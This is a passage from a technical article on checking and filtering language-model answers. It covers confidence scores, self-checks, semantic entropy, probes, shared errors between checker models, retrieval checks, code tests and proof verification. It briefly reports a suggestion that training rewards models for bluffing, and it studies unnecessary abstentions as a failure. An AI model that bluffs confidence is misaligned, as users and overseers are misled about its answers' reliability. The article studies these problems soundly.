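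The loop releases the candidate answer if its score clears a threshold. The model calculates the probabilities anyway as it writes, so the check needs no extra calls. For models whose companies don't show users these probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the finished answer through a separate open model and using that model's probabilities, although these measure the open model's uncertainty and not that of the model that wrote the answer.

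Both scores measure confidence in a particular wording rather than in the fact it expresses. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Washington as the first American president, but that probability is split between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so each version scores lower. The summed score also falls as answers get longer. The mean score corrects for length, but it can hide a single improbable token. If a sentence has 19 tokens at 99% and a date at 10%, the mean score corresponds to 88% per token, and the sentence looks safe. Using the lowest token probability would catch the date, but it can also flag a sentence for an unusual adjective.

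### Asking the model about its answer

A second approach is to show the model its own candidate and ask whether it is true. The method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who worked at Anthropic. The prompt gives the question and a "proposed answer", then offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The program doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads the probabilities of the two options as the next token:

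P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

This costs one extra call, and a short one, because the model has to produce only a single token.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples made it much better calibrated. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also improved performance on short answers, but helped less with code and mathematics. Models of every size found it easier to judge the answers of smaller models than their own. This makes sense because a model writes an answer that it rates as likely, and the same calculation then influences its judgment of that answer.

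The extra call is worth making only if it beats the probabilities that come free with the answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models with between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters. Each model picked the multiple-choice option with the highest mean score, and then judged whether its pick was correct. One test was ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. The other was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The share of wrong answers for the strongest model, Qwen-7B, was:

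| Confidence score | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-check | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Summed score | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

On ARC, the self-check is a big improvement on the mean score. Qwen-7B answers 602 of 1,000 questions correctly. At 80% coverage, the self-check withholds 181 wrong answers and 19 right ones, while the mean score withholds 103 wrong and 97 right. But the mean score is a weak baseline, with an AUROC of 0.555, barely better than chance.

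The summed score also needs no extra call, and it left fewer errors than the self-check in three of the four columns. Part of that advantage may come from better answer selection, since Phalod evaluated the summed score on the options it would have selected. On ARC, it left fewer errors at 80% coverage even though its AUROC was lower than the self-check's, at 0.753 against 0.886. On TruthfulQA, it also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.667.

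Some of the other models did much worse. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of 0.363, so it usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, scored 0.494. Rewording the verification prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620. These are small models, and within the Qwen family the self-check improved with size, from about 0.77 to 0.89 on ARC. Size may help less with misconceptions, because a model that learned a popular myth from its training text and repeats it in an answer will probably also accept it when checking that answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation for the contrast between the tests, but notes that they also differ in several other ways.

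Stated confidence is a simpler version of the same idea. The program prompts the model to give a confidence level, say from 0% to 100%, and compares that number with the threshold. This takes a few extra tokens or one short call, and it works even when the model's provider hides the probabilities.

The confidence number a model writes is itself generated text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the answer. It can also be too coarse for filtering answers, for instance if the model writes "90%" after most of them. Kadavath and colleagues tried training models to state their confidence in steps of ten percentage points, saw no large gains in early experiments, and turned to a numerical output instead. Phalod's review of later work concludes that stated confidence can be well calibrated in some settings and depends heavily on how one asks for it.

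### Comparing several answers

A model that is guessing should give different answers when asked again. The simplest measure of this is the share of extra samples that agree with the candidate answer. Kalai and colleagues used the smallest version with GPT-5, asking twice. By their rounded figures, this check passed about 86% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones.

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the comparison to long texts. The model writes N further texts from the same prompt, and a comparison step tests each sentence of the candidate against each of them. In one version the result x is 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The sentence's score is the average:

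inconsistency = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Checking a 20-sentence biography against ten samples requires generating ten more biographies and making 200 comparisons. A program can then cut the sentences with high scores.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a common set-up. The model writes the candidate at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token, and writes the samples at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. The program then sorts the samples by meaning. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a small language model for that task. If a share p_k of the samples falls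 in group k, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_M log p_M)

Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The right answer is St. Louis, though the organizers had first awarded the Games to Chicago. Ten samples might come out like this:

| Meaning | Samples | Share | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | "St. Louis" (3), "It was St. Louis" (2), "St. Louis hosted them" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
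| Chicago | "Chicago" (2), "The host was Chicago" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| London | "London" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all differed. Treating the six wordings as six separate answers would give 1.70 and make the model look far less certain than it is. If nine samples gave one city and the tenth gave another, the entropy would be 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would release an answer in that case but withhold this one, even though St. Louis is right.

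The entropy score is the same for every candidate answer to a question. If the candidate were "London", the entropy would still be 0.90, but only 10% of the samples would agree with the candidate, down from 60%. A loop that draws its candidate at random should therefore check agreement too.

Grouping can also go wrong by separating answers that agree. The answer "St. Louis, during the World's Fair" implies "St. Louis", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a rule that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in separate groups and raises the entropy. The set-up for low-resource languages avoids the implication test by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, whatever its language, and grouping answers whose lists have a similarity above 0.75.

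Checking an answer against ten samples requires generating ten extra answers and comparing up to 45 pairs in both directions. The extra computation doesn't always produce a better check. Yang and colleagues compared several scores on mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B, using a measure from 0 to 1 that averages how well a method identifies the problems the model can solve and how well it identifies the ones it can't. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, while the lowest token probability from a single answer scored 0.76. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57, so the attempt at an answer supplied much of the useful information.

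In long answers, a false claim changes the model's predictions for the text that follows. If a biography names the wrong university, the model may then name the wrong town with low uncertainty. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, checking their claims against the web. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 first ones. Uncertainty about the next token roughly halved within one token of a fabrication.

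So the first false claim is the easiest to catch, which is another reason to check sentences one by one during generation, as EVER does. Testing each claim without showing the model the earlier sentences should also help.

### Questioning the draft

Chain-of-verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2023, separates claims from the draft in this way. It has four steps:

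1. The model writes a draft.
2. It lists questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers each question in a fresh prompt that leaves out the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

For example, a model asked for composers born in Vienna might list Schubert, Mozart and Beethoven. The verification questions then ask where each was born, and if the model answers "Salzburg" for Mozart and "Bonn" for Beethoven, it can remove both names. This works because the first prompt can draw on any strong link with Vienna, which all three composers have, while a direct question about a birthplace points to one fact. In a loop that abstains, a mismatch can count as a failed check.

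A draft with m claims needs m + 2 further calls if each question gets its own prompt. Skipping the fresh prompts in the third step saves calls but makes the check unreliable, because the model may copy its own mistake from the draft.

The method can't help if the model's memory of the fact is wrong or missing, which also limited EVER when it had no web search.

### Probes on hidden states

Between reading a question and writing a token, a model calculates long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These are its hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts whether the answer is right. In the simplest case the formula is

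P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers that researchers fit to answers they have already marked right or wrong, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which outside users don't have for most commercial models.

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states over all tokens of an answer and trained a probe on the result. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions, calls to software tools and summaries of scientific papers. Their score averages the value of decisions to release or withhold answers over every possible threshold. It ranges from 0 if all decisions are wrong to 1 if all are right. On a task where half of the model's answers are correct, an estimator that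 always outputs 50% scores 0.75, so scores in the 0.70s are unremarkable.

| Confidence estimate | Multiple choice | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Raw probability, recalibrated | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe on middle layers | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement over the raw probability comes from recalibration, which needs labelled answers but no hidden states. The probe adds a useful further improvement for tool calls but hardly any for summaries.

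Probes often lose accuracy on new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues saw this with a related method, which adds an output to the model that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Unlike a probe, it required retraining the whole model. After training on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85.

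The same output did change sensibly when given new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model's estimated chance of answering correctly was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%.

### Where the signal comes from

Probes show that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, but they don't show how the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku by finding features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model declines by default because a "can't answer" circuit is already active and leads it to reply that it has too little information. When the question is about something familiar, such as the basketball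 player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that circuit and the model answers. When the question is about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines.

To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, or suppressed the features for "unknown name" or "can't answer". The model then quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

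The same misfire can occur naturally when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiar name may still switch off the default, and the model then invents a plausible answer. The circuit reacts to how familiar the subject is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact in question. A confidence score that depends on the same features would be too high in these cases. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so other mechanisms may contribute.

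Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, every possible token has a score. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention:

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

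The sign of this margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers then split the margin into contributions from individual parts of the model. A small set of parts, typically about 5% of the total, clearly affected it. Parts that favor answering tended to act in the earlier layers, while parts that favor abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold removed nearly all mistaken abstentions, whereas strengthening the abstaining parts even a thousandfold had little effect on mistaken answers. But a small classifier that read these parts separately was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin and made less than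 half as many mistaken abstentions.

Declining comes first in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the push to answer comes first in these ten models. The models, methods and questions differ, so both accounts may be right. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no definite answer or that depend on a passage that lacks the needed fact. Their results show that a model can answer despite an internal warning sign, which is why reading its internals can help. The results are less informative about ordinary questions whose answers the model has learned wrongly, because there may be no warning sign to read.

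### When the model repeats its mistake

The main weakness of self-checks is that they can miss false answers the model has learned. The model tends to give such an answer every time, in which case its samples agree and the semantic entropy is zero.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples from the same model and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are ones that sampling can't catch.

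They then tested the main checks on each kind of error separately. These are average AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions:

| Check | Extra cost per answer | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | One short call | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on other questions | Almost none | 0.89 | 0.75 |
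| Probe, trained on similar questions | Almost none | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy is among the best checks when a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample, but it does worse than chance, scoring below 0.5, when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Samples for these self-consistent errors almost all agree, while samples for a right answer sometimes differ, so the right answer looks less certain.

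No threshold can filter out self-consistent wrong answers. Suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong answers in the running example are self-consistent. At the strictest setting, the loop releases an answer only if every sample agrees. If 450 of the right answers pass that test, the loop releases them along with at least 100 wrong ones, a risk of at least 18%. Extra samples can expose a few more inconsistent errors, but they can't expose these 100.

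Every check in the table loses accuracy on repeated errors, but P(True) and probes lose less because they don't rely on disagreement between answers. Tan and colleagues suspect that these errors come from widespread misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they didn't test this.

### Bringing in a second model

The natural reply is to have a different model do the checking. Tan and colleagues found some encouragement for this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the original probe:

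combined score = (1 − w) × own probe + w × second model's probe

Here w is a weight chosen on separate validation questions. When both probes were trained on similar questions, the average AUROC for repeated errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86. The method requires one pass of the answer through the second model.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

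This is consistent with the 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started from all the questions the first model consistently got wrong, many of which the second, larger model may have answered correctly. Multiple choice also allows fewer possible wrong answers than free text.

Kim and colleagues also found that a checker that compared candidates with its own answers overrated models weaker than itself, because it passed wrong answers that it shared with them. It underrated stronger models, because it couldn't credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. In a loop, shared errors raise f and a weak checker lowers s.

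Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that each judge the same claims. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of false claims that they accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁)) × √(f₂(1 − f₂))

In the running example, two checkers that each pass 20% of the 400 wrong candidates would both pass 16 of them if their errors were independent. The study used one type of probe to read the hidden states of 15 open models, and the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, 39 and 33 wrong answers would pass both checkers. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second checker passes only 10% of wrong candidates, the number falls to 25. It therefore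 makes sense to put accuracy before family when choosing the second model.

The measurements are consistent with this. With that type of probe, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Tan and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.836 when the added model was another Qwen, and to 0.845 when it was a Llama. Adding a Llama with 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.879.

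Using a different kind of model as the checker may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models at grading work against a set of criteria. Their errors were correlated, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more computation.

Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, and two models that accept both share that error. Depending on the models, up to 37% of the claims that two models' written verdicts both accepted were false, and this test alone proved that at least 11% were. The test can't detect an error when both models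 accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. If a model learns to be consistent, most of its errors will be of this kind.

Supervised probes can find some of these hidden errors. The same researchers trained one to pick out false claims among those both models had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The probe worked as well with hidden states from one model as with those from both, which again favors a more accurate checker over a more varied pair of models. Developers who rely on a probe should therefore train it on labelled answers to their own users' questions, including errors their model repeats.

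## Checks against documents, tests and formal proofs

External checks, such as consulting a published document, running a program or using a proof checker, can expose a false belief that a model keeps repeating and a second model shares. These checks differ in how much a pass proves. A supporting document shows only that somebody wrote the claim down. A passing test shows that a program worked on particular inputs, and an accepted formal proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms.

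### Checking claims against documents

A document check starts by splitting the answer into claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, and a source might support two and contradict the third. Each claim needs to make sense alone, so "she won two" has to become "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" before the system can look it up.

The system then searches for passages about each claim, usually by matching keywords, comparing meanings, or both. Finally, a model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. This is easier than recalling the fact from memory, because the passages should contain it.

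*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) builds these steps into a loop for engineering documents. It works like chain-of-verification, except that the model answers its verification questions from retrieved documents instead of from memory. If its confidence in a claim is low, the system fetches more documents and tries again, and it flags any claim it still can't verify. The loop scored 71.4 on a measure of factual accuracy, compared with 60.8 for retrieval without verification. The models were old and the evaluation was small, so the design is more useful than the numbers. Outdated engineering standards caused 8% of the errors, and checking against those same documents would not have caught them.

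An earlier system, *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses a smaller model to check a larger one. The larger model answers from a batch of passages and cites the ones it used. The smaller model receives only the question and the cited passages, and writes its own answer. If the two answers share enough pairs of consecutive words, the system releases the larger model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the parts that agree, adds new passages and tries again.

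The smaller model makes a good checker because it has memorized less and can't easily fill gaps in the citations, so a missing or irrelevant source tends to change its answer. Across three sets of questions, CaLM beat earlier methods by an average of 1.5 to 7 percentage points. But it never abstains. When it reaches its limit on attempts, it releases the last candidate, even though that candidate failed the check. Counting shared word pairs is also a crude test, since two long answers that differ only in a date share nearly all of those pairs.

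### When the documents lack the answer

A system can also check the documents before it checks the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, calls a set of passages sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible answer to the question from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can run it on live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

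When the retrieved passages lacked the information needed to answer a question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Retrieval also made them abstain less overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable because some of the documents did contain the answer.

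Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would withhold many right answers, because the models were right on 35–62% of such questions. Sometimes they remembered the answer, guessed correctly between two options, or knew the rest once a passage supplied a missing fact. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence to predict which answers were wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts, the combined method raised its accuracy by more than 5% over using confidence alone. The method gave no improvement for Gemma 27B on a harder set, where that model got only 18.4% of questions right.

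*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, using the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The wiki could answer 700 of the questions, while 300 concerned features it documented only later. A single search for five passages made models more likely to admit that they didn't know the answers to those 300. The improvement was significant in 38 of 40 configurations, each a single model with extended reasoning on or off. This seems to conflict with Joren and colleagues' earlier study, but their abstention rates also cover answerable questions, and their models were older.

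More searching undid some of this gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of searching if they judged their passages insufficient, correct abstentions fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Fetching ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstentions. Extra passages on related topics probably make it harder to notice that the key fact is missing. In line with this, removing the background story from each question, which had steered the search towards familiar topics, increased correct abstentions in all ten models tested.

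Repeated searching is still useful when one search does not find everything a question requires. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. For a question about the specifications of the server used in Project X, one search may find the project's documents and another may be needed for the server. The *Minecraft* results suggest that a separate checker should decide when the context is sufficient, because the model that writes the answer may accept too little.

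The same study shows why a checker needs a separate verdict for "no evidence". One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the old wiki listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points. A checker that treats missing evidence as contradiction would make the same mistake and reject true claims about anything new.

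Missing documents can also cause unnecessary abstentions. Even for the answerable *Minecraft* questions, the search found the target passage only 91% of the time. At that rate, 54 of the 600 right candidates in the running example would lack their main source, and the check might withhold them. In *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, giving the model Qwen3.6 five retrieved abstracts raised its abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9%. When the right document was missing, the model treated the others as evidence that the answer was unavailable, even for some questions it could answer from memory when given no documents. Models also abstain when the documents are sufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured a rate of 12% for the large model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and found that smaller models tended to abstain more often in such cases.

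Documents often cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that telling models to use only the material they were given mostly stopped them from inventing the missing part. The main remaining failure was an answer that got the covered parts right but added an unsupported claim. Checking each claim can catch that addition.

### When the documents are wrong

Joren and colleagues count a passage as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because a live system can't determine whether the answer is correct.

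Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how models respond when a passage they are given is false. For example, Setiawan took a passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, changed the name to Anne Archer, and put the passage among four others that didn't contain the answer. Setiawan told three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain if the passages were insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the answer was missing, but 41.6% of the time when one passage was false. Of those 41.6%, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

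One remedy is to ask the question again without documents and abstain if the two answers conflict. This cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3%, but it discarded many right answers. That loss is inherent in the method, because a system retrieves documents for questions on which the model's memory may be wrong. Setiawan also tried a separate model that looks for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer. This withheld fewer right answers, but missed the error when the model's memory agreed with the false passage.

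Larger models may detect a planted name more often, but no model can detect a well-written falsehood without information about the subject from outside the passage. Other sources can provide that information if they got it independently rather than copying the same mistake.

### Running the program

A test runs a candidate program and compares the result with the expected one. If a sound test fails, the program is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, since the program may still fail on inputs the test didn't include.

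The bug-repair system that Cambronero and colleagues built at Google shows how much a language model can add to tests. In the first filter, a model predicts from the bug report whether a repair attempt will succeed. The system skips the bug if the probability of the word "success" is below 50%. The prompt includes guidelines that engineers wrote after studying 50 other bugs. By these guidelines, a promising report describes a clear problem, points to the relevant code, suggests a small fix, and gives enough information to reproduce the error. With the guidelines, attempts succeeded on 21% of the bugs the system kept, compared with 17% without them.

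Once the agent has a patch, the system rebuilds the affected code and runs its tests. A model then uses the bug report and the original code to write a "fix specification", a list of properties that a correct repair should have. In a second call, the model compares the patch with this list and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

Writing the specification first makes a large difference. Among patches that had survived the tests, a judge given the specification passed 76% of the good ones and 42% of the bad ones. A judge that instead read a log of the agent's whole attempt passed nearly all the good ones, but also 93% of the bad ones.

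The patch filter also helps when the system attempts every bug, though less than in combination with the first filter. The table shows the chance that a patch is right on the 174 human-reported bugs:

| Patch filter | All bugs | Only bugs that pass the first filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 21% |
| Tests, and a yes from the judge | 16% | 29% |
| Tests, and top quarter of the judge's scores | 21% | 35% |
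| Tests, and top tenth of the judge's scores | 29% | 53% |

Running the build and existing tests without a judge raised the figure only from 11% to 14%, so most patches that passed were still wrong. Strict filtering also withholds good patches. Averaged over the bugs, the judge's yes-or-no verdict let a good patch through 54% of the time, compared with only 16% for the cut-off at the top tenth.

A test that reproduces the reported bug is a much stronger check. For 50 bugs reported by tools that detect faults such as memory errors, half of the patches that passed this test were acceptable. Keeping only those in the top tenth of the judge's scores raised the share to 62%. When a reviewer was shown four patches that had passed the test, there was a 74% chance that at least one was acceptable. If the test is good and reviewers have time, showing them a few more patches may therefore help more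 than adding another filter.

Some failures are hard to test for. If two parts of a program use the same memory at once, a patch that adds a lock can fix the error and pass the test, but make other parts of the program wait too long. A generated specification can also be wrong. One bug report asked for a change in number formatting in a particular case, but the agent changed it everywhere. The specification hadn't limited the change to that case, so the judge accepted the patch.

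### Proofs that a model checks

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which a computer can't run like a program. Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a language model to check them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser repairs it. The loop repeats until the verifier approves a solution. If the system reaches its limit on attempts first, it can report "No solution found".

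All three parts run on Gemini, so the verifier can share the generator's mistakes. Still, separating the final answer from the reasoning that produced it helped the model detect errors it had missed. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may have missed them because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning misleadingly supports a wrong conclusion.

Aletheia can also search the web for outside evidence. This greatly reduced citations of invented papers, but subtler errors remained. In one case, the model cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. Checking only that the source exists would not have caught this error.

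How reliable Aletheia's answers are depends heavily on the problems:

| Problems | Attempted | Answered | Result on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad level (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 30 | 29 | 96% accuracy |
| PhD-level exercises (FutureMath Basic) | Not stated | Under 60% | Over 82% accuracy |
| FirstProof, run A | 10 | 6 | 4 right |
| FirstProof, run B | 10 | 6 | 5 right |
| Open Erdős problems | 700 | 212 | 63 valid, of 200 that experts could grade |

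FirstProof is a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia on it. Both answered the same six problems and declined the other four, either by returning "No solution found" or by returning nothing before the time limit. The headline result of six solved problems counts only the better of the two answers to each, which experts had to pick. Three of the twelve answers were wrong, and one of the other nine was disputed, with five of seven experts accepting it.

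A final check by Gemini stopped one more wrong answer, to problem 3. It also classified run A's proof of problem 7 as fixable and released a revised version, but experts found a critical flaw in it. Other AI systems produced proofs of two of the declined problems that experts accepted, though one proof had undisclosed human guidance. Aletheia therefore declined at least some problems that AI could already help solve.

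The Erdős problems are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a public website tracks which remain open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that an earlier version of Aletheia declined to answer 488 of 700 open problems, so experts had about 70% less to read. Of the 200 answers they could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed. A weaker base model partly explains this, but any imperfect checker would let through a larger share of wrong answers on open problems, because each attempt is unlikely to be correct in the first place.

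A stricter verifier can also reject valid proofs. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) failed in three runs to validate Aletheia's correct proof of problem 7, because the proof relied on an unstated convention. When the researchers supplied that convention and an outline of a known solution, the agent withdrew its objection. Specialists often leave such conventions unstated, so a verifier that demands every detail will withhold many correct proofs.

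Proofs checked by language models have remained competitive since then. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a formal follow-up to FirstProof, in which four systems were graded independently. Nature reported that the best system, from ETH Zurich, vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers before submitting them and solved six of the ten problems. Other research agents store intermediate results for later use once a language model has approved them, which *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes from formal proof checking. If a false result is stored, every argument that uses it inherits the error.

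### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so sounding convincing doesn't make an invalid proof more likely to pass.

This makes f, the share of wrong candidates that pass, almost zero for the formal statement. An invalid proof could still pass if the kernel had a bug or somebody added a false axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so an added axiom is easy to spot.

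The proof's author therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote an ordinary proof of a result about plasma physics, and Claude Code helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel guaranteed that the proof was correct, which neither model could do alone. Rechecking also makes later edits safe. Aria, the team of agents described in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, rewrites its accepted Coq proofs in a better style and runs each new version through the checker again.

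The guarantee doesn't cover explanations of the proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a result that the AI system Aristotle had proved in Lean. The formal proof was hard to read, so the author produced an ordinary version with much help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. That version may contain mistakes even though the Lean proof is valid.

A valid proof may also prove the wrong statement. Of Aletheia's 63 valid answers to Erdős problems, 50 did not address the intended question. Some of the published problems contained transcription errors or omissions that made them too easy. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because it had not been given the website's conventions. If the system had translated all 63 answers into Lean with the same misreadings, a perfect proof checker would have accepted every one, and 79% of the released answers would still have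 addressed the wrong question.

Correct copying doesn't always prevent this. Aletheia found a valid solution to a nontrivial version of Erdős problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Experts then worked out that Erdős had misstated the problem there.

A language model that translates the user's question into Lean can introduce an error, so someone who understands the problem has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This takes work, but usually far less than reading the proof, because a theorem that takes a few lines to state may take thousands to prove.

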